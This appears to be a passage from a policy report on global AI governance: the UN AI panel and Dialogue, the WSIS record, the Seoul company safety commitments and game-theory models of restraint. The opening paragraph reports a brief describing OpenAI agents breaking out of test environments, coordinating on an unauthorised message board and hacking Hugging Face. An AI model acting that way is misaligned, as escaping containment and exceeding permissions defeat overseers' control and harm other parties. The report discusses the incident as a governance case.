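The panel published a 50-page preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue. It covers seven areas, including AI research, the economy, security, human rights and culture. Its main warning is that policymakers need evidence before they act, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late".

The panel can also publish short briefs on single subjects. A September brief on AI agents that act against their operators' wishes described how a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments in July, coordinated through a message board they had no permission to use, and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the UN Security Council took up the risks of frontier AI days later, on 23 September. It was the Council's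 first meeting devoted to the safety of increasingly capable systems.

Bengio briefed the Council himself and, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also asked for faster incident reporting. The brief can't have been the only reason for the meeting, which France had arranged as the Council's president, but it gave diplomats an account of a recent incident from a source other than the company involved.

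### Is the panel independent?

The best-known model for a scientific panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments help to choose its questions, comment on drafts and approve the summaries, while scientists write the reports. This makes it hard for a government to disown the findings, but a full round of reports takes six or seven years, and approval has become harder as climate politics has grown more bitter. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by Tony Oweke for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the UN's AI panel with the IPCC. Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for the bloc of developing countries, so he knows the bargaining first-hand, but from one side.

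He recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the AI panel ran and more influence over nominations. Richer countries refused any channel that governments might use to pressure the scientists. Nearly everyone agreed that technology companies should have no influence. Governments also limited UN agencies to administrative help, because the agencies compete with one another for money and mandates.

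Keeping companies out has been harder in practice. Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. In response, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

A tie to a company's past donor is weaker evidence of bias than a salary from the company, and a panel with nobody from industry would know less about how the newest models behave. The panel's rules are a bigger weakness than its members' ties to industry. Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the panel, and the resolution that created it did not settle how the panel would set its procedures. At the IPCC, an assembly of all member governments sets the conflict-of-interest policy. The AI panel could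 answer much of the criticism by publishing every member's income and funding from AI companies and their backers, and by keeping members off chapters about their employers.

### Comparison with the International AI Safety Report

The AI summits already had their own scientific report, the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned at Bletchley Park and Bengio has chaired from the start. An interim version came out in May 2024, before the Seoul summit. The first full report followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, before New Delhi. About 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers who comment on the drafts. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

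| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Climate change | What general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how to manage them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI |
| Who is behind it | Member governments | The AI summits, mainly Britain | The UN General Assembly |
| Governments' part in the text | They approve the summaries | Their nominees comment on drafts | None |
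| Rhythm | Six to seven years | Roughly a year, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs in between |

The summit report is better placed than the UN panel to cover safety. It has a narrower subject, more writers, and a secretariat inside an institute that tests AI models, while the UN panel has to address everything from farming to culture in one yearly report. But a government that was never invited to Bletchley has little reason to treat a report from a British ministry as its own, and almost every government had a chance to vote on the UN panel.

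The two reports have the same chair, address many of the same questions and draw on a small pool of experts, so they could easily duplicate each other. They would do better to divide the work. The summit report could assess the technical evidence on dangerous capabilities, and the UN panel could refer to it and concentrate on what the findings mean for countries without an AI industry. Keeping both also means that if Washington refuses to deal with the UN panel, or a future host loses interest in the summit report, governments would still have the other.

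### After May 2027

The second Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, seven weeks before the Geneva AI summit. The panel's next report is due in April. The Dialogue's co-chairs are the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. In the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), de Mooij explains that the co-chairs have a harder task than their predecessors because they also have to hold talks between governments to agree "common understandings" on the priorities for governing AI. These will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when the General Assembly will decide what happens to the Dialogue and the panel.

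This gives governments a text to dispute, and they have already started. On 25 November 2026 a General Assembly committee voted on a Russian draft about the UN's role in AI and its support for the panel and the Dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that it passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States, Britain, Japan and Switzerland were among the opponents. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft tried to influence the 2027 review before the real discussion had begun. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part in the second Dialogue.

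Fifteen months earlier, the same governments had created the two bodies by consensus. The objections in November were partly about procedure, so the vote doesn't mean that 57 countries want to close them. The United States comes closest to wanting them closed. At the Security Council in September, Michael Kratsios warned that talks on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The co-chairs could lower the risk by keeping the agreed text very short and putting everything else in a summary under their own names, as in Geneva. A common definition of an AI incident would be a good candidate for the agreed text. Bengio has asked for one, companies want better reporting, and de Mooij notes that the United States and China have reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. If governments can't agree even on a definition, the summary would still record their positions.

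The Dialogue's survival should not depend on whether the text succeeds. The IGF went through two renewals in ten years before it could plan ahead, and the Dialogue faces its first renewal after only two meetings. In September 2027 governments could extend it for five years, with a fixed budget for delegates from the poorest countries and an advisory group whose members serve for more than one session. That would allow for one or two failed negotiations and take the Dialogue past the next American presidential election.

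## Writing promises that can be checked

The Global Dialogue and the IGF give governments and companies a yearly occasion to report on their earlier promises. This only helps if they worded those promises so that other people can tell whether they kept them. A checkable promise contains four things:

- a named party, so that readers know who has to act;
- a measurable act, which two people with the same evidence would judge in the same way;
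- a date;
- a reporter, meaning someone other than the party who has the job of publishing the result.

"Every signatory will connect 90 percent of its secondary schools by 2010, and the ITU will publish each country's figure" specifies who must act, a measurable target, a deadline, and who will publish the results. "Schools should have better internet access" specifies none of these.

The main penalty for breaking a declaration is embarrassment, and a government faces little of that if nobody can tell whether it kept its promise. A checkable promise isn't necessarily ambitious, though, since a government can promise what it was going to do anyway.

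### The ten Geneva targets

Governments set ten targets for 2015 in the World Summit on the Information Society's *Plan of Action* (2003). Eight were about access. Six of these covered villages, schools, research centres, libraries, hospitals and government offices, one covered radio and television, and one was for more than half of the world's people to have information technology "within their reach". The other two targets concerned school curricula and the presence of all languages online.

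The targets had a clear date but did not require any country to connect anything. Governments called them "indicative" and agreed only that countries "may" take them into account when setting their own.

The plan's eleven action lines, from infrastructure to ethics, were even looser. Governments were to "take appropriate action on spam" under the security line. A few items had dates. Countries were encouraged to write national strategies by 2005, for example, but again no one was responsible for checking whether they did.

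In the plan's section on follow-up and evaluation, negotiators called for comparable indicators and a regular index, but they named no organisation to produce them. According to ITU's *Conclusions and way forward* (2014), nobody assessed the targets worldwide until 2010. A partnership of international agencies published the indicators in 2011, eight years after the summit and four before the deadline. The partnership defined 49 indicators for the ten targets and three for an eleventh target it proposed, on connecting businesses. By contrast, the experts who tracked the UN's Millennium Development Goals, set in 2000, had met regularly since 2002.

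The partnership published its final assessment in June 2014.

| Target | Finding in 2014 |
|---|---|
| 1. Villages | Rural mobile phone coverage on course, but internet access and use behind |
| 2. Schools and universities | The vast majority of schools online in developed countries, with wide variation elsewhere |
| 3. Research centres | Typically all online where figures existed, but a few countries still short |
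| 4. Libraries, museums, post offices and archives | All or nearly all public libraries online in almost half of the 30 countries that answered |
| 5. Hospitals and health centres | At least three-quarters of hospitals online in almost 80 percent of the countries that answered |
| 6. Government offices | A central government website in every country, but only a little over half with links to local government sites |
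| 7. School curricula | In most countries, fewer than 10 percent of teachers trained to teach basic computer skills |
| 8. Radio and television | Television in about 80 percent of the world's households, but only 42 percent in Africa |
| 9. Languages | English articles down from 46 percent of Wikipedia in 2003 to 15 percent in 2013 |
| 10. More than half the world's people | Almost one mobile subscription per person, but only about 40 percent of people using the internet |

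The ITU summed this up as "mixed results", which may be generous because better-connected countries were more likely to send data. Only 25 countries reported on museums and 19 on digitising their archives. There were no data on the use of computers for patients' records.

For health, the reviewers found a substitute measure in the number of medical institutions in developing countries connected to a service that gives them online access to scientific journals. That number rose from 792 in 2003 to 5,584 in 2013, and it was useful because someone had been counting since 2003.

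ITU said monitoring was poor because the targets were vague, statisticians had no part in writing them, and few policy-makers had heard of them before 2010. It recommended revising such targets about every five years, because the technology changes too fast for a ten-year list. AI targets would need revising more often than that.

### Internet growth and who can take credit for it

When WSIS ended in 2005, 972 million people were online. ITU (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76 percent of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, and that 2 billion remain offline. The gap between countries is still wide. In high-income countries, 93 percent of people are online, compared with 32 percent in low-income countries.

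Participants in the WSIS process often mention this growth. ITU's *Chair's Summary* (2024), from an anniversary event in Geneva that Albert Rösti chaired, describes a "17-fold" increase from 972 million to 5.4 billion, which is actually less than sixfold. The error did no harm, but it suggests that nobody at the event was responsible for checking its claims of success.

The bigger problem is the implied credit. Fewer than 400 million people used the internet in 2000, so the number had already more than doubled by 2005, before the summits could have had much effect. Several other causes explain most of what followed:

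- **Mobile networks.** ITU called the mobile phone the main agent of growth. There was one subscription for every five people in 2003 and almost one per person ten years later. At least a 3G signal now reaches 97 percent of the world's population.
- **Prices.** The typical price of a basic mobile data plan has fallen to 1.2 percent of average income worldwide. In the least developed countries it is still 6.1 percent, which helps to explain who remains offline.
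- **Private investment.** Companies were putting tens of billions of dollars into networks in developing countries before the Tunis summit, as the UN's own financing task force reported.

Governments also contributed, for example by licensing competing phone companies. But according to the ITU, most ministries hadn't heard of the WSIS targets until 2010, so they can't have been following them before then. The summits may still have helped less directly, as when Kenya set up a national task force before the Tunis summit.

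Better evidence could show how much difference the summits made. One test would compare the places on the Geneva list with places left off it. If the targets mattered, schools and libraries should have gone online faster than small businesses with similar budgets. Another would compare countries that wrote a national strategy because of WSIS with similar neighbours that did not. Researchers could also look for budgets and laws that cite the Plan of Action and check whether the spending would have happened anyway.

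It is too late for the first two tests for most of the targets, because nobody recorded the starting point in 2003. Organisers of an AI summit could avoid this by publishing the starting point on the day of signing, for example by listing which companies already let outsiders test their models.

### What companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 had a named party from the start. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, lists 16 companies:

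- from North America: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI;
- from Europe and the Middle East: Mistral AI, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute;
- from Asia: Naver, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu AI.

Four more companies, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia, signed the commitments, bringing the total to 20. The UK government last added names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

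Each company promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit. In it, the company would:

1. set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards;
2. explain how it would keep the risks below those thresholds;
3. say what it would do if a model reached one;
4. in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards could keep the risks below the thresholds.

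The companies also agreed to be open about how they carried all this out, unless that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. They promised only to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and others took part in assessing the risks. The text does not name anyone to report on whether the companies complied.

### Who met the Paris deadline

Outsiders such as METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, did the reporting anyway. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 published frameworks, from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six signatories had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

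Whether the last two companies kept their promise depends on what counts as a framework. IBM had summarised its existing practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its own devices.

The deadline seems to have made a difference. Velasco and colleagues credit the summits' regular schedule with turning discussions into firm commitments, and several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published their frameworks within days of the Paris meeting. But the Seoul summit didn't prompt all 12 frameworks. Anthropic had published its policy in September 2023, before Bletchley, and OpenAI says its own followed Bletchley. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't sign and haven't published frameworks, but companies that refuse to sign may be those that never intended to write one.

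### Independent scores for the frameworks

A published framework may still contain very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored all 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0 percent, for no mention, to 100 percent. A company that wrote "we will" scored higher than one that wrote "we may consider".

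| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Amazon, Microsoft | 18% each |
| Nvidia, xAI | 16% each |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The standard is deliberately high, so a low score was unsurprising in such a young industry. But a company that copied its competitors' best passage on every criterion would score 51 percent, so companies could have promised much more without inventing anything.

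The passages an outsider would need in order to check a company's promises were often the weakest. Every company scored below 25 percent on saying how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" without defining them. Several measured their risks against what competitors were doing, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

These scores rate documents, so a company with good habits but a short document would do badly. They also depend on the choice of criteria. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while another rating, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasons for every mark, so readers can check whether it was too generous.

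A good score doesn't prove that a company keeps its promises, either. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report on its test results, although it had committed to sharing them. In tests of hacking ability, Grok 4 also exceeded specific limits that xAI had set in its draft framework. xAI removed those limits from the final framework, published that August.

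### Promises that companies later changed

Companies have good reasons to revise their frameworks, because the science is young and the models change every few months. The Seoul signatories expected revisions and agreed to explain them publicly. But Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell an honest correction from a retreat unless the company publishes a record of its changes.

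Anthropic's policy has changed the most visibly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026. In version 2.2, from May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, from February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It argued that stopping alone would not make the world safer if competitors carried on, and instead promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

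Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitment is open to argument. It agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds, regardless of what competitors did. But the signatories also agreed that their approaches "may evolve", and Anthropic announced the change and gave its reasons.

The competition argument has some force, since one company's pause might only give the lead to a less careful rival. The Seoul text was meant to solve this problem by having all the leading companies make the same promise at once, but it could not, because no one checked whether the others would also stop. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, made reversing a change in version 3.0 its first recommendation to Anthropic. It still rated the company's framework as comparatively detailed, but said that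 the industry's frameworks in general had "weak teeth".

Laws are beginning to provide some of the missing checks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. But punishing companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. The EU partly avoids this problem by requiring companies that sign its code of practice to send the AI Office a framework that meets criteria they didn't choose alone.

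### New Delhi and the Hiroshima process

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, leading AI companies, including Indian ones, made new voluntary commitments. They promised to share anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills. They also promised to strengthen tests of how well their models work in different languages and settings.

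Both promises are useful, but neither would stop a dangerous model. Outsiders can check the first by looking for the published findings. The second is harder to judge, because a company could count almost any additional test as an improvement. The safety institutes' joint exercise of 2025, which covered ten languages, could be a starting point for a more precise promise. For example, a company could promise that its safeguards would refuse harmful requests as often in Telugu as in English.

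The G7 has gone further with a standard reporting form. Its Hiroshima process, named after the host city of its 2023 summit, produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code. Companies answer the same questions about topics such as how they identify risks, secure their models and label AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers online. About twenty organisations took part in the first round.

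A shared form lets readers compare companies, which is difficult when each company designs its own framework. Readers can also see when a company refuses to answer. But the OECD publishes the answers without verifying them. The G7 leaders, whose texts at Évian left out the OECD framework, could ask the safety institutes to check a sample of the answers.

### Scoring a Geneva target and a Seoul commitment

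The table applies the four tests to Geneva's tenth target, on access for more than half of the world's people, and to the Seoul promise to publish a framework. Each text gets 2 points for a test it meets, 1 for one it partly meets and 0 for one it doesn't.

| Test | Geneva target 10 | Seoul promise to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Named party | 0 | 2 |
| Measurable act | 1 | 1 |
| Date | 2 | 2 |
| Someone else reports | 1 | 0 |
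| Total out of 8 | 4 | 5 |

The Geneva target scores zero for naming a party, because the whole world was supposed to reach it together. "More than half" is a number, but governments didn't define "access" or say which technology they meant. The world had passed half well before 2015 if access meant a mobile subscription, but not if it meant a home internet connection. ITU's *Final WSIS Targets Review* (2014) found that 41 percent of households had a home connection in 2013, up from 16 percent ten years earlier. The target gets full marks for its date. It gets one point for reporting, because governments asked international organisations in general to follow progress without giving any of them the job.

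The Seoul promise names the companies and sets a deadline. Anyone can check whether a company has published something, but the cases of IBM and Samsung show that the parties hadn't agreed on what counts as a framework. Nobody was assigned to report, so the promise earns no credit for reporting.

The totals are close, but the two promises failed in different ways. When the world fell short on internet access, no government had broken a promise. After Seoul, observers could name the six companies that had published nothing, and METR and SaferAI could report on this without permission because publishing is a public act. Checking a promise about something hidden, such as how a company protects its models from theft, would require an official reporter with access.

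The promise not to build a model whose risks are too high was the most important thing the companies agreed to in Seoul, and the hardest to check. The companies are named, but each sets its own thresholds, judges its own safeguards and decides whether to tell anyone.

The main danger of insisting on checkable promises is that companies may offer whatever is easiest to count. A summit host can reduce this danger by splitting an important promise into acts that someone can observe. A promise to pause, for instance, can be split into setting a threshold, testing the model against it, and telling an outside body the result before release. Each step can have a date and a witness, even if the company still decides whether to pause.

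The Swiss hosts of the Geneva summit in June 2027 could ask companies to sign a text like this: "By 1 December 2027, each company below will publish the test results that would lead it to delay a release. It will report any model that reaches them to a named safety institute within ten days, and give written reasons for any later change to the list. The institutes will publish a table of compliance by 1 February 2028." Fewer companies would sign this than signed in Seoul, and the institutes would need the right to see the companies' test results. But a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a text that five of them signed and others could check would be worth more than one with twenty signatures and nobody assigned to report on compliance.

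## Judging how far the internet record applies to AI

Checking whether a promise is kept matters most when somebody gains by breaking it. Few governments would gain by leaving the internet's common root zone, but a government that secretly trained a dangerous AI model might gain a great deal. Much of the internet record may therefore be a poor guide to the hardest parts of AI safety, though people who know both fields disagree about how far it applies.

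### Who thinks the comparison holds

Komaitis (2023) made an early case for the comparison in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance*, published the day the Bletchley Park summit opened. Komaitis, who had spent almost ten years at the Internet Society, wanted AI governance to involve civil society and many other kinds of participants, and to include developing countries from the start.

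Pielemeier and colleagues argue that WSIS succeeded partly because governments did not pursue a treaty or centralise internet rule-making. They also praise governments for leaving technical standards to existing bodies and letting each country adapt the action lines. They concede that WSIS produced few tangible outcomes and little accountability.

The aftermath of the Dubai conference supports them in the case of the internet, but it isn't evidence of what happens when a technology becomes dangerous unless governments hold back.

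*From Firms to Computation* (2025) presents ICANN as a successful case of shared governance, with clear roles, a say for those affected and penalties that increase in steps. ICANN has these features, but it also had an unusually easy problem, because all its critics wanted the domain name system to keep working.

Charles Mok wrote on CircleID that comparing the AI summits with WSIS is "like comparing an apple with a horse". He thinks the AI summits have become roadshows where hosts look for investment deals. His stronger objection is that the internet's founders wanted "one world, one Internet", whereas many governments see a national AI as a way to protect their language and culture.

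In comments on a related CircleID article, Mark Datysgeld said the internet differs from AI because it has a root zone. Everyone needs the same root, so whoever controls it has power over everyone. But anyone can copy a downloadable AI model, retrain it and run it without asking permission.

### Nuclear, aviation and other precedents

Many writers prefer to compare AI with nuclear weapons. They usually propose an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Hatz found that most studies of the idea also stress its limits. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and nothing like Hiroshima has given governments a shared view of the danger. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

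Some of the studies Hatz reviewed draw on civil aviation, which has an international standards body, strong national regulators and a system for learning from accidents and near misses. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report drafted mainly by Chinese institutions, takes its precedents from nuclear safety, climate science, trade and public health, but not from the internet.

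Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, avoids choosing a single precedent. Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, an American research institute, suggests three:

- the internet model for AI that poses minimal risk;
- the nuclear model for AI that poses serious risks, takes large resources to build and depends on physical equipment that inspectors can monitor;
- the genetic engineering model for AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain.

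This is more useful than arguing about whether AI as a whole resembles the internet. But incentives to comply matter as well as the level of risk. Air traffic control deals with deadly risks, yet countries follow its conventions with little enforcement because a pilot who ignores them is in danger too.

### Coordination and restraint

Political scientists distinguish two kinds of cooperation problem. In a coordination problem, each side does best by doing what the other does. In a prisoners' dilemma, each side does best by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it, but both are worse off if both break it than if both keep it. Below, "restraint" refers to the prisoners' dilemma. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, warned against treating the prisoners' dilemma as the only obstacle to cooperation.

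The table gives invented payoffs for two governments, where a higher number is better.

| What the governments do | Keeping one root zone | Holding back a dangerous AI capability |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 3 each | 3 each |
| One breaks it alone | 1 each | 4 for the one that breaks it, 0 for the other |
| Both break it | 1 each | 1 each |

If one government leaves the common root zone while the others stay, its payoff falls from 3 to 1 because its citizens lose contact with part of the internet. It would therefore stay even if nobody were watching. If one government cheats on an agreement about the AI capability while the others comply, its payoff rises from 3 to 4, so it needs some other reason to keep its word.

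The two governments can have that reason if they face the same choice repeatedly, because one that cheats can expect the other to stop holding back once it finds out. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, worked out when this threat is enough to deter cheating. The example below applies his condition to the payoffs in the table.

Suppose a government values each round half as much as the one before. Keeping the agreement gives it 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 and so on, which adds up to 6. If it cheats and the other side finds out after one round, it gets 4 in that round and 1 in every later round, which adds up to 5 with the same discounting, so it does better to keep the agreement. If the other side needs four rounds to find out, cheating is worth about 7.6, and the agreement fails.

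The general rule follows in three steps, where *w* is the weight a government places on each next round and *n* is the number of rounds needed to detect cheating:

1. Keeping the agreement is worth 3 / (1 − *w*).
2. Cheating is worth (4 − 3*w*ⁿ) / (1 − *w*), because the cheat gets 4 until it is found out and 1 afterwards.
3. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when *w*ⁿ is one third or more.

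| Rounds needed to detect cheating | Lowest weight on the next round that keeps the agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.87 |

Even a government that cares fairly little about the future will therefore not cheat if the other side can detect cheating at once, but only a patient government will hold back if detection is slow.

### What the illustration assumes

These numbers are an illustration and do not estimate how any government behaves. They rest on several assumptions:

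- There are two governments with identical payoffs.
- The rounds continue with no known end.
- The other side always detects cheating after the same number of rounds.
- After that, both sides race forever.
- The reward for cheating stays the same, and no cheat ever wins outright.

The last assumption is the most doubtful for AI. If being the only one to cheat is worth 10, the weight a government must give future rounds for cooperation to hold rises from 0.33 to 0.78 when cheating is detected after one round, and from 0.76 to 0.94 when it is detected after four. A government that believes a short lead in AI would settle the contest for good has even less reason to hold back.

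Fear of the race, by contrast, makes restraint easier to sustain. If both governments expect a race to end in disaster and value the race at −5 instead of 1, the weight needed after four rounds falls to 0.58. Restraint could even become a coordination problem if both knew exactly where the disaster began, because crossing that line would hurt the cheat as well. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* makes this point about global warming and cites research by Barrett and Dannenberg, who found that uncertainty about the threshold turns the problem back into a prisoners' dilemma. Nobody knows at what level of capability people would lose control of an AI system, so governments can't rely on a shared threshold yet.

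Fearon objects to sorting problems into the two types. He argues that in most negotiations, governments first bargain over which agreement to adopt and then have to enforce it. The root zone dispute fits his description. Every government wanted a single root, but they argued for more than a decade about who should supervise it.

Fearon also found that when governments expect to deal with each other for a long time, an agreement is easier to enforce, but they have more reason to hold out for better terms because they will live with those terms for years. In his model, governments don't bargain seriously over an agreement that nobody could enforce, because they can sign it without intending to keep it. This may help explain why so many governments signed the New Delhi declaration.

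His objection means that a host may still find an agreement on a coordination problem slow and bitter to reach, even though it needs little policing once it exists.

### Sorting the AI safety agenda

| Issue | Mainly | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A common format for incident reports | Coordination | Each government can read and compare the others' reports |
| Common methods for testing models | Coordination | One institute can use another's results, and developers avoid repeating tests |
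| Reporting one's own incidents | Restraint | Silence avoids embarrassment and hides weaknesses from rivals |
| Delaying a public release | Restraint that outsiders can easily observe | A rival could win customers, but everyone would see the release |
| Limiting training or secret use | Restraint that is hard to observe | The work takes place inside data centres, and the reward may be a military lead |

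The internet record should help most with formats and test methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists incompatible national standards among the cross-border problems of AI because they can split markets and make safety measures less effective. It also lists costs of coordination, such as long negotiations and less room for countries to try different rules.

Some of the bargaining that Fearon describes will happen here too. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) predicts that countries will gain disproportionate influence over AI governance if they get others to use their preferred frameworks. Britain and China each have reasons to want their own testing procedure to become the common one. Still, each would gain more from a shared procedure than from two that nobody can compare.

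Sharing results is harder than sharing a reporting format. According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), rivalry makes governments less willing to share assessments, risk thresholds or vulnerabilities. It proposes starting with willing partners, such as the United States and Britain, because even partial coordination reduces uncertainty about how others will respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also recommends shared evaluations, standards and incident reports, but argues that their value depends on who takes part and whether they cover the relevant activities. A shared reporting format would be of little use if the companies with the most dangerous models did not use it.

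The two kinds of restraint in the last two rows need very different agreements. Governments would know about a forbidden public release within hours, which corresponds to detection after one round in the illustration, but they might not learn about a forbidden training run for months. A host who wants a first agreement on restraint would therefore do better to start with releases, although a government could then keep a dangerous model for its own use without breaking the agreement.

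Internet diplomats also faced problems of restraint and handled them badly. Governments at WSIS promised to act on spam, and nobody checked whether they did. At NETmundial, the United States had text on mass surveillance removed, and no government could easily have found out whether others had stopped spying. These cases are a better guide to limits on secret AI training than the root zone.

Scott Barrett, an economist at Columbia University, takes a similar view of climate talks. In his slides, he describes the international system as "very bad at enforcement" and "very good at coordination", and suggests giving it work it can do. A treaty can sometimes turn an enforcement problem into a coordination problem. *Earth stewardship* gives the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions as an example. Once enough trading partners had joined, a country gained by joining too.

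### Speed

The dispute over the root zone lasted eleven years after the Tunis summit without doing much harm, because the zone kept working and the benefits of breaking away did not grow. An agreement to hold back AI would come under more pressure every month as the benefits of breaking it grew.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause frontier AI development when one is six months behind the other. Their models are frozen, but both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the trailing country cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen model. If it waits a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. The leader therefore has less and less time to detect cheating and respond, even though the visible gap stays the same.

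In Gan's main example, both countries find the agreement worth its cost until nearly month 19 of a planned 36. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about month 32, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement is worth its cost only until month 11. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. But the direction of the effect depends only on computing power continuing to grow, which suggests that a pause should also limit new chips.

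Gan's result is more hopeful than the simple illustration in one respect, because detection does not have to be certain. At the start of the pause, a roughly one-in-three chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating unattractive. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, which may be more risk than its rival will accept.

Checks built into chips could help with detection. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concludes that, as long as nobody had disabled them, such checks would probably make an agreement more stable, because a party that cheated would find it harder to build a large lead.

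Speed also affects coordination, though less severely. The format of the root zone can stay the same for decades, while tests of AI models can soon become too easy, as Britain's Zero Energy did. Governments that agree on test methods will have to keep revising them, so they need a standing technical group more than a finished text.

### The number of actors

Coordination gets easier as more countries take part, because each country that uses the common root zone gives the others more reason to stay, but restraint usually gets harder, because each additional party might cheat. As a rough illustration, if each party has a 95 percent chance of keeping its word, two parties will both keep it 90 percent of the time, but ten will all keep it only 60 percent of the time.

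Gan notes that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and have a large shared stake. Frontier AI has an advantage here, since the United States and China own most of the computing power and a few companies build the leading models. But cooperation is harder when rivals are closely matched. If the country that is behind has as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A pause is therefore easier to police now, while China has less computing power, than it would be if China had as much as the United States.

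Other writers stress how many people can use AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) finds that AI moves faster than climate change, involves more diverse actors and has more immediate effects on competition. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) concludes that AI is harder to govern than the arms control cases it examined, because software is easy to copy and has both civilian and military uses.

People disagree partly because they have different stages of AI in mind. Few organisations can train a frontier model, but almost anyone can copy one after its developer publishes the files. Nuclear weapons never became that easy to spread. Vermeer recalls that President Kennedy feared 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, partly because the weapons need materials that governments can track.

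An agreement to stop a dangerous model from spreading therefore has to take effect before the model is released, while governments are still dealing with a handful of companies. After that, they would need the cooperation of everyone who had a copy.
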